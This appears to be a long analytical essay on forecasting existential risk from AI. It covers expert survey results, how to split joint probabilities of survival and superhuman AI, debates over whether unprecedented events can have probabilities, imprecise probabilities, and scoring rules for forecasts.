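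The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For the main question, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

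| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk about twelve times as high by 2030, and five times as high by 2050 and by 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

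The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, with a median of 15% by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute then calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought other dangers were also substantial.

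The slow scenario describes progress only up to 2030, so its 2% is not the risk of never reaching superhuman AI. An expert who assumed slow progress until 2030 could still expect superhuman AI in 2050, and the 2% would include the danger from it. The difference between 2% and 10% is therefore the effect of fast progress before 2030, and the effect of never reaching the threshold could be larger.

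Several of the other questions concerned harms that humanity would survive:

- **A major harm event.** The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it will come by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.
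- **Authoritarian government.** Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of them will become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about progress, the median expert expected little change.
- **Cybercrime.** Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.
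- **Restrictions on AI.** Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

A world with superhuman AI and two fewer large democracies would count as a success under a single probability of surviving and reaching the threshold. The question about restrictions also matters because, if governments may hold back AI, a forecast of when it will reach a threshold is partly a forecast of what they will do.

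Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, one wave earlier, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050. Someone who accepted the 80% and thought AI perfectly safe could not give a joint probability of survival and AGI above 80%, and a reader might mistake the remaining 20% for a risk to survival.

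A reader also cannot multiply the 80% by the 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe in the rapid scenario to get a 72% chance of surviving and reaching AGI. The 80% is for non-physical work at any time this century, while the rapid scenario includes physical tasks and has to happen by 2030. Avoiding a catastrophe is also different from surviving, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive. And the AGI question depends on the panel's agreement, so a system that killed everyone before the panellists could respond would not count as AGI.

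Averaging the scenarios would hide the effect of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel in 2025, reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the middle scenario. A commenter objected that the post had probably misreported these answers, so the weights are only illustrative. If the middle scenario's risk lies between the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. A single figure of 6% would not show that the risk might depend heavily on how fast AI advances.

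Even the separate medians are not a consensus. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### When merging loses little

The strongest argument for a joint figure is that survival alone may be too low a standard. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so someone who accepts it can group a world that never reaches technological maturity with an extinct one. The chance of surviving and reaching maturity is then close to the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though not identical, because a civilisation can reach maturity and still be in a dismal state.

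Critics reply that the two kinds of failure are not morally equivalent. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction. The priority of preventing stagnation depends much more on which futures a person considers desirable, and how desirable. Someone content with a long, happy future at today's level of technology has no reason to count stagnation as a loss comparable to extinction.

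For Anna and Ben, how much the joint figure leaves out depends on the value of survival without superhuman AI. Call this value v, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and survival with superhuman AI is worth 100. The expected value of the future is then 54 + 0.095v for Anna and 54 + 0.38v for Ben. If v is 0, both values are 54 and the joint figure loses nothing. If v is 20, the values are 55.9 for Anna and 61.6 for Ben. If v is 100, so that only survival matters, they are 63.5 and 92. The ban is worthwhile for Anna if v is above about 63, but for Ben only if it is above about 95.

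Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a reason to set v very low, at least for people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching if

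(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Measured in years of life, survival without superintelligence is worth about 3% as much as survival with it. Anna's and Ben's expected values are therefore 54.3 and 55.1, and the joint figure is an excellent summary.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to life expectancy, for a total of 60. The highest acceptable risk is then one third, so Anna, who thinks a launch has a 40% chance of killing everyone, should refuse, while Ben, who puts it at 10%, should go ahead. Neither could make that decision from their shared figure of 54% alone. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on humanity surviving.

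Merging has a different justification in Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. The argument concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation simulates its own history in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. It concludes that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, almost no posthuman civilisations want to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. A civilisation is posthuman, roughly, once it has developed the technologies we can already see are physically possible, especially powerful simulations.

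The argument uses a merged quantity, p, which is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage. If N is the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, the original formula gives the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations as

f = pN / (pN + 1)

If 1% of civilisations become posthuman and each runs 1,000 simulations on average, f is 10/11, or about 91%. Here p has a definite meaning, even if nobody knows its value. It also makes sense to group extinct civilisations with those that survive without advancing, because neither runs simulations.

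Even in this formula, merging survival and the milestone into one number hid a mistake for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that civilisations that never become posthuman may contain far more people than those that do. Suppose one civilisation never becomes posthuman and has 1,000 billion people in total. Another becomes posthuman after 100 billion people have lived, and simulates its history once. With p at one half and N at 1, the formula puts a third of all people in simulations. The correct fraction is 100 billion out of 1,200 billion, or about 8%. The fraction p shows how many civilisations failed to become posthuman, but not how long they lasted.

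Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The first is to assume that civilisations that don't run many simulations have, on average, at most a million times as many people before any posthuman stage as those that do. If the simulating civilisations averaged 100 billion such people, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to exceed this limit, which would take a population of 20 billion about 100 million years. The second repair is to compare only people at a similar point in history, such as those born around the time of the first fast computer processor. A civilisation that lasts long after that point has no more of these people than one that ends soon after it.

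Combining survival and the threshold in one number may be safe over a period as long as 100 million years. Bostrom and Kulczycki think that a species like ours would have ample time in such a period either to go extinct or to develop posthuman technology. If they are right, survival without reaching the threshold becomes very unlikely over a long enough period, so a joint figure loses little information. But most headline probabilities cover a decade or a century, when humanity could well survive without reaching the threshold. Ben gives that outcome a 38% chance.

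### Three numbers instead of one

The probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 100%, so three suitable numbers determine all four. The most useful set is P(reach), P(survive given reach) and P(survive given that nobody reaches the threshold), all with the same deadline. These correspond to separate disagreements about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it will be and how safe the world is without it. They also let a reader work out what a ban or a race would do.

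Someone who has already published a joint figure needs to add only two more, P(reach) and the total chance of survival. A reader can calculate from Anna's 54%, 90% and 63.5% that she gives a 36% chance to reaching the threshold and going extinct, and 9.5% to surviving without reaching it. Adding only the total chance of survival would not be enough, because a reader who knew just her 54% and 63.5% could work out that she put extinction at 36.5%, but not how much of this came from worlds with superhuman AI.

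Without such numbers, other people have to guess. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities and looks for values that reproduce various experts' published totals. It calls these values rough guesses, only loosely linked to what the experts have said.

Three numbers still don't show whether the survivors are in control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could avoid extinction and still be permanently disempowered. Anyone who cares about the difference needs a fourth number, the chance that people keep control if they survive and reach the threshold. If Anna put that chance at one half, her 54% would split into 27% with people in control and 27% without.

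Another approach replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a measure of how good the future would be. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats the value of the future as the chance of "Surviving" multiplied by "Flourishing", the future's value if we survive. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines Surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. If survival without superhuman AI is worth 20, Anna's Surviving is 63.5% and her Flourishing is 88, while Ben's are 92% and 67. Forethought argues that there is more room to improve Flourishing than Surviving, and making that comparison requires both factors.

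Using many numbers also has a drawback. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which assigns a probability to each premise of a long argument, warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. It also suggests that the overall chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 may be less ambiguous than some of the premises. Anna's three numbers avoid a long chain and fit in one sentence: there is a 90% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, a 60% chance that humanity survives if they do, and a 95% chance that it survives if they don't.

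## Whether an event without precedent can have a probability

Anna's three numbers show what she believes, but they give nobody else a reason to believe it. No one has yet built AI that outperforms people at every task, so she can't have counted how often humanity survives it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that such figures are guesses and that governments should not rely on them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

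1. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic of a probability in only three ways: with similar past cases, with a model of the world that both of them trust, or with a proven record of good forecasts.
2. Human extinction through AI has no similar past cases.
3. Nobody has a trustworthy model of it.
4. Nobody has a proven record of forecasting anything like it.
5. The published probabilities are therefore guesses, and a sceptic has no reason to adopt any of them.

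Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events, and they accept that better evidence could one day make forecasts of extinction from AI respectable. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they praised quantitative forecasting in general in a new preface and mentioned that Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. But they thought the latest estimates of existential risk from AI were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

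### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum according to how well past cases guide them. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast because it is less clear which past events are comparable. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

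Human extinction through AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

They concede that this is a difference of degree, since no event comes with a single correct reference class. A simple formula shows how large the difference can be. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

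(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of times it has happened in n trials. No technology has ever killed everyone, so s is 0. Someone who compares AI with 1,000 past inventions gets a risk of about 0.1%. Someone who compares it with nine great transformations, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, gets 9%. The insurer's answers differ by a fifth, but these differ by a factor of about 90. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if any technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count.

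Even so, the sceptical argument may overstate the need for past cases. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *On the Probability Concept* (1933), considered someone budgeting for a new business. If the owner expects conditions very different from those similar businesses have faced, it is sensible to budget for the expected conditions, however unusual. The older businesses matter only as far as the owner thinks the new one will resemble them. An insurer makes the same kind of judgement about drivers, though with far more evidence that next year's will behave like last year's.

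Some of de Finetti's contemporaries defined an event's probability as the frequency it would approach if the trials went on for ever. He replied that this frequency is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning about probability. Suppose a country's infant mortality keeps falling towards zero. The proportion of all children ever born there who die in infancy would also approach zero, but an insurer who assumed that none of this year's infants would die would lose money. Applying the definition to this year's infants alone would require imagining infinitely many more, because their number is finite. If events without such a frequency had no probability, we could not assign a probability to an infant's death this year either.

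### Models people can trust

A good model can make up for missing precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. Nobody has observed one, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

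Suppose, for illustration, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a century, and that impacts with ten times the energy are always a tenth as common. If ruining agriculture takes 10,000 times that energy, an impact that large would happen about once in a million years, which gives a 0.01% chance per century.

Nobody has a similar rule for getting from small failures of AI systems to human extinction. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid calculation. Even if it is right, it helps predict only when AGI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

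A reader who commented on their essay saw another difference between asteroids and AI. Asteroids would come whether or not humans existed, so astronomers can estimate the danger without any human response, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI poses no danger without human action, because nobody would build it. Forecasters might imagine AI becoming more capable while safety work does not advance, but companies also make their systems more controllable in order to sell them, so it is unclear what "no response" would mean for AI.

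People can still build explicit models of AI risk, but neither explicitness nor a precise estimate makes a model trustworthy. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its estimate on 11 claims. Its writer had published an earlier version about a year before, and concluded that the method used to adjust that result was completely wrong and had lowered the estimated risk more than tenfold. Most of the increase since then came from correcting the method, not from news about AI.

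No model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong. If M means that the model is right and X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(M) × P(X given M) + P(not M) × P(X given not M)

Suppose a model estimates a risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which ten come from the possibility of error. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom making this point about low-probability risks, and infer that forecasters who follow his advice must be guessing.

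That inference would also count against asteroid forecasts. These differ from AI forecasts because scientists can test the parts of the asteroid model separately, for example by counting new impacts, and so can justify a small allowance for error. In an AI forecast, the allowance for error may make up most of the estimate.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The subjective account of probability requires neither past cases nor a trusted model. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, worked it out in 1926, and de Finetti independently a few years later. On this account, every probability is a credence, and a person's credences show in the bets they are willing to make. In Hájek's example, someone who values a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads at 50 cents has a credence of one half in heads.

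Credences still have to obey rules. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and credences are incoherent if they would lead someone to accept one. In the simplest case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. They would pay 51 cents on each side for a bet that returns $1 if it wins, so they would spend $1.02 and get back exactly $1.

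The same thing can happen with forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose Clara gives a 25% chance that some catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity this century. When someone asks about causes, she gives a 10% chance that AI will cause the first such catastrophe and 5% that something else will. A bookmaker sells her a bet on any such catastrophe for $25, then buys two bets from her, one on AI as the cause for $10 and one on any other cause for $5. Each bet pays $100 if it wins.

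| | No catastrophe | AI causes the first one | Something else causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on any catastrophe, which Clara bought | −$25 | +$75 | +$75 |
| Bet on AI, which she sold | +$10 | −$90 | +$10 |
| Bet on another cause, which she sold | +$5 | +$5 | −$95 |
| **Clara's total** | **−$10** | **−$10** | **−$10** |

Each bet seems fair to Clara on its own, but together they cost her $10 whatever happens. Her prices are inconsistent even if no real bookmaker exploits them, because she values the same prospect at $25 as a whole and $15 when it is split into two parts.

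The argument depends on a close link between belief and betting, which fails for extinction. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so even a person who was sure of it would pay nothing for the bet. A better way to measure someone's belief is to ask whether they find extinction more or less likely than drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, then adjust the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely. If that takes ten red balls, their credence in extinction is 10%.

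Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. Clara could repair hers by lowering the total to 15%, raising the chance of an AI catastrophe to 20%, or raising the chance of another cause to 15%. All three would protect her from the bookmaker equally well, though the second would double her estimate of the danger from AI. De Finetti's slogan that probability does not exist has added to the suspicion that his account lets people assign whatever probabilities they like. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who write that researchers in various fields share this suspicion and give physicists and forensic scientists as their main examples.

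Enough evidence can overcome this objection to the subjective account. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Dora gives the biased coin a 1% chance and Ed gives it 90%. If 100 tosses produce 70 heads, that result is about 3,700 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one. Dora should then be about 97% sure of the bias and Ed more than 99.9% sure, so the shared evidence has brought their opinions close together. Forecasters of extinction have no comparable series of trials, and they also disagree about what the existing evidence implies.

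### Uncertainty, ignorance and 50%

The distinction sceptics use most often comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight called a prospect a risk when people can calculate its chances, as with dice, or estimate them from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He called it uncertainty when the situation is so nearly unique that they have no group of similar cases to count. By that standard, extinction through AI is uncertainty. But Knight also observed that people in business make estimates under uncertainty all the time and judge how far to trust them.

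Forecasters sometimes try to turn uncertainty into risk by breaking a question into pieces. In a reply posted by Jhrosenberg, one researcher called nuclear war almost a textbook example of Knight's uncertainty, but thought this method would bring it closer to risk. The method works for any piece that has its own statistics, such as how often conventional wars break out. For AI, the best data are about the early steps, and there are still no data on the step from superhuman AI to extinction.

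Scott Alexander argues that lack of knowledge is no reason to withhold a probability. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unfamiliar process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He gives heads a 50% chance in all three cases, although he knows a lot about the first and almost nothing about the last. In his view, a probability expresses how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

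Applying this to AI, he writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know quite a lot. They know, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start low. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so their estimate should be higher than for the average technology.

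*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode by Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, rejects the 50% rule as insane. A good argument against the rule is that a person with no information could divide the future in more than one way. They could give 50% each to extinction through AI and everything else, or 33% each to extinction through AI, extinction through something else, and survival. They would have no reason to choose one list over the other.

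The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a related puzzle by the philosopher Jake Chandler, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose you know only that AI will take between one and two years to get from human level to superintelligence. If you spread your confidence evenly over that time, you give a 50% chance that it takes less than 18 months. But you could equally think in terms of speed, which is between half a transition and one transition per year. If you spread your confidence evenly over speed, the chance of less than 18 months is 67%, even though your information is the same.

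Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on the 50% rule. He points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters whose numbers for political events behave as probabilities should. The numbers rise and fall with the news, and a trader who relied on them would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If critics still refuse to call these numbers probabilities, he offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and use them the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

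This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that one-off events cannot have probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that such events can have them. They doubt that skill at forecasting impeachments carries over to forecasting extinction, and the new name doesn't address that doubt.

### Explanations instead of credences

Masrani and Chugg have a more fundamental objection to p(doom). They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and then try hard to refute them. They don't defend the idea that probabilities are frequencies, and they would still object to p(doom) if its users were perfectly coherent. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani extends Popper's approach to decisions, arguing that people should propose courses of action, criticise them, and repeat the process for as long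 as the importance of the decision warrants. They should then choose the idea that best survives criticism, without calculating which has the highest expected value.

On this view, a p(doom) of 10% gives a critic very little to examine, while an explanation gives more. If someone claims that AI systems will seek power because training rewards them for it, a critic can ask which kind of training does this and look for systems in which it doesn't happen. If the explanation fails, a number based on it should be abandoned too.

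Popper also argued, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Both the dangers of superhuman AI and the methods for controlling it depend on such discoveries. But people can have some idea of whether a discovery is likely without knowing what it will be. A drug company, for example, can reasonably expect to find new medicines over the next decade even though it can't describe them yet.

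Alexander denies that probabilities replace reasoning. He compares reporting that Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither report is an argument, but a listener learns from either one that someone knowledgeable found some arguments convincing, and can go and read those arguments.

The Popperian method is also hard to apply under a deadline. Masrani says that if more than one idea survives criticism, people should keep criticising until only one does. But a government that must decide this year may still have two ideas left, one better if superhuman AI is dangerous and the other better if it is safe. To choose between them, it will have to consider how likely the danger is, whether or not it uses a percentage.

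Molly Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" that listeners interpret very differently. She also thinks some of the most important risks have no clear reference class. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear war to predicting the 2024 US election using only the results of elections before 1804. Acton still thought such forecasting was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask what would raise the danger, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea.

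Her best evidence is from the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. News headlines ranged from "probably won't" to a flat no, while President Biden called an invasion a distinct possibility. The Metaculus crowd gave 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The numbers made the growing danger easy to see. But one success proves little about accuracy, and forecasters could draw on many earlier invasions and on the Russian troop buildup at the border.

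Hickman also shows how numbers can reveal the structure of a disagreement. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both would become more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic's estimate would rise to one in 1,000, but the worrier's only to 10.2%, because the worrier already gave such an attack an 80% chance while the sceptic gave it 1%.

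The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it, is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. For the total to be one in a million, the chance of catastrophe after an attack could be at most one in 10,000. The worrier's numbers are consistent if the risk would fall to 9.2% in a century without the attack. Hickman's slip supports her case for numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and would become "more serious".

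### Using a range

Someone may agree that credences should be coherent and still find it absurd to choose between 4% and 5%. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that not every probability has a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's historical appendix recounts. Later philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, developed this idea into imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise, coherent credences, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on.

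A range of probabilities can come from disagreement between people. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts, one group concerned about AI risk and the other sceptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. An outsider with no reason to trust either group more could adopt the whole range.

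A range of probabilities can also come from one person's doubts about the inputs. Suppose Farah thinks the chance of superhuman AI this century is between 20% and 75%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives is between 0.5% and 40%. If she allows every combination and multiplies the two chances, her estimate of the risk of extinction through superhuman AI this century ranges from 0.1% to 30%.

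Even precise probabilities for two events give only a range for the chance of both if nobody knows how the events are related. Suppose someone puts the chance of reaching a superhuman threshold at 80% and the chance of survival at 90%, without saying whether one affects the other. The chance of both is at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 70%, and it can't exceed the smaller figure, 80%. Choosing a single figure in that range requires an assumption about how dangerous the technology is.

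Every member of Farah's committee agrees that extinction through AI is less likely than a coin landing heads and more likely than a one-in-10,000 chance, so she thinks so too. She has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six, which has a chance of about 17%. This is different from thinking the two equally likely, because then a slightly higher chance of a six would make her think the six more likely. With her range, she would still have no view.

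A range can also distinguish Alexander's coins. Every member of the committee gives the fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but their answers for a coin of unknown bias may be anything from 0 to 100%. Defenders of single numbers reply that a single probability also reflects the amount of evidence behind it, in how easily it changes when new evidence arrives. On the usual assumptions, one head raises the chance of another from 50% to 67% for a coin of unknown bias, but only to 50.5% for a coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. So two people with a p(doom) of 10% can differ in how much a surprising experiment would change their estimates, and they could show this by saying in advance what their estimates would be after it.

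That reply doesn't explain why many people prefer to bet on known odds. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A range of 0 to 67% for blue can fit both choices if people dislike unknown odds. Some economists think people just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

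### When a range stalls

Imprecise probabilities may not settle what Farah should do. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) gives the philosopher James Joyce's rule that a rational person must prefer one action to another if it is better according to every probability in the set. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk of extinction through AI. If it costs 0.01% of the value that extinction would destroy, every member of her committee supports it, because even the most optimistic expects a benefit of 0.05%. If it costs 1%, the most optimistic member expects a net loss, but the most pessimistic expects a benefit of 15%, so the rule doesn't determine whether she should support the programme.

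More decisive rules exist, but each has a drawback. Levi's rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set, so Farah may fund the programme or refuse. Another rule, used by the methods that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses, judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Farah would then fund the programme, just as she would have if she had said 30%. Bradley, whose thesis on scientific uncertainty favours imprecise probabilities, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

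The philosopher Adam Elga objects that ranges can also make people turn down free money. To apply his argument to Farah, suppose her range is for a catastrophe that would leave someone to pay the winner of a bet. One ticket costs $9 and pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and another costs $90 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $99 and always pays $100, a guaranteed profit of $1. The first ticket is a good buy only if the chance of catastrophe is above 9%, and the second only if it is below 10%. Anyone with a single number would want at least one of them, but Farah's committee disagrees about both, so she may refuse each in turn and miss the guaranteed profit.

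Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case. Farah can also easily avoid the difficulty if she knows that both tickets are on offer, because every member of her committee would buy the pair. The difficulty remains when the offers come one at a time and she doesn't know what will follow.

Ranges can also behave strangely when people learn something. In dilation, a range widens whatever the new information turns out to be. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates this with two coins, one fair and one with an unknown bias. Before anyone looks, the chance that they match is exactly 50%, because the fair coin is equally likely to agree or disagree with the other. If people then see that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the other is also heads, so the range becomes 0 to 100%. The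 same happens if they see tails. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) notes that people then seem certain to know less after learning something. Defenders of ranges can answer that people never knew anything about the second coin, and that the original 50% concealed this.

Some ranges never narrow. If Farah's set includes every possible opinion about a coin, it includes the opinion of someone who has already seen a million tails. After 100 heads in a row, that person would still give the next head a chance of about 0.01%, and other opinions in the set change even less. Her range therefore stays at 0 to 100% however many tosses she sees. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this problem is much more widespread than philosophers had realised.

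Evidence can shift a range of 0.1% to 30%, but it doesn't always narrow it. Suppose Farah sees something ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her range becomes 1% to 81%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would make it 0.01% to 4%. Her range moves at all only because she has excluded extreme opinions, such as Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's. She has to justify stopping at 30%, just as she would have to justify choosing 5% over 4% if she gave a single number.

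### Which kind of meaning is in dispute

All of these arguments assume that the event has been defined. Clara and the bookmaker would end up arguing over her bets if they disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe.

Ramsey and de Finetti show what makes an estimate coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute this, but they argue that so little evidence constrains the estimate that it is too arbitrary to be useful to a government. Knight's distinction helps explain why evidence is so scarce, but it does not rule out forming a credence. Masrani and Chugg question the estimate's usefulness on different grounds, because they think criticizing explanations should take the place of assigning probabilities.

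Alexander and Hickman make a good case that numbers help people communicate, notice contradictions and record how news changes their minds, but they do not show that any estimate of the chance of extinction is accurate. A range better reflects how limited the evidence is, but it helps less with a close decision.

An event without precedent can have a probability in the sense that a person can hold a coherent degree of belief about it and revise that belief for good reasons. But there isn't enough shared evidence to lead another reasonable person to a similar number.

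## Whether anyone's estimate can be checked

People trust a good weather forecaster without following her reasoning, because they can compare her past forecasts with the weather. A similar record could give a sceptic reason to adopt someone's p(doom) even when the evidence behind it is thin. But the record would have to be long enough to separate skill from luck, and come from questions that call for the same skill as forecasting extinction.

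### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A perfect score is also 0, and worse scores are more negative.

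Suppose Gita gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and Hugo gives 90%.

| Forecast | Brier, if it rains | Brier, if it stays dry | Log, if it rains | Log, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Hugo, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Hugo does better if it rains. But if it rains on 70% of days like this one, Gita does better on average, with a Brier score of 0.21 against his 0.25 and a log score of −0.61 against his −0.76. Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

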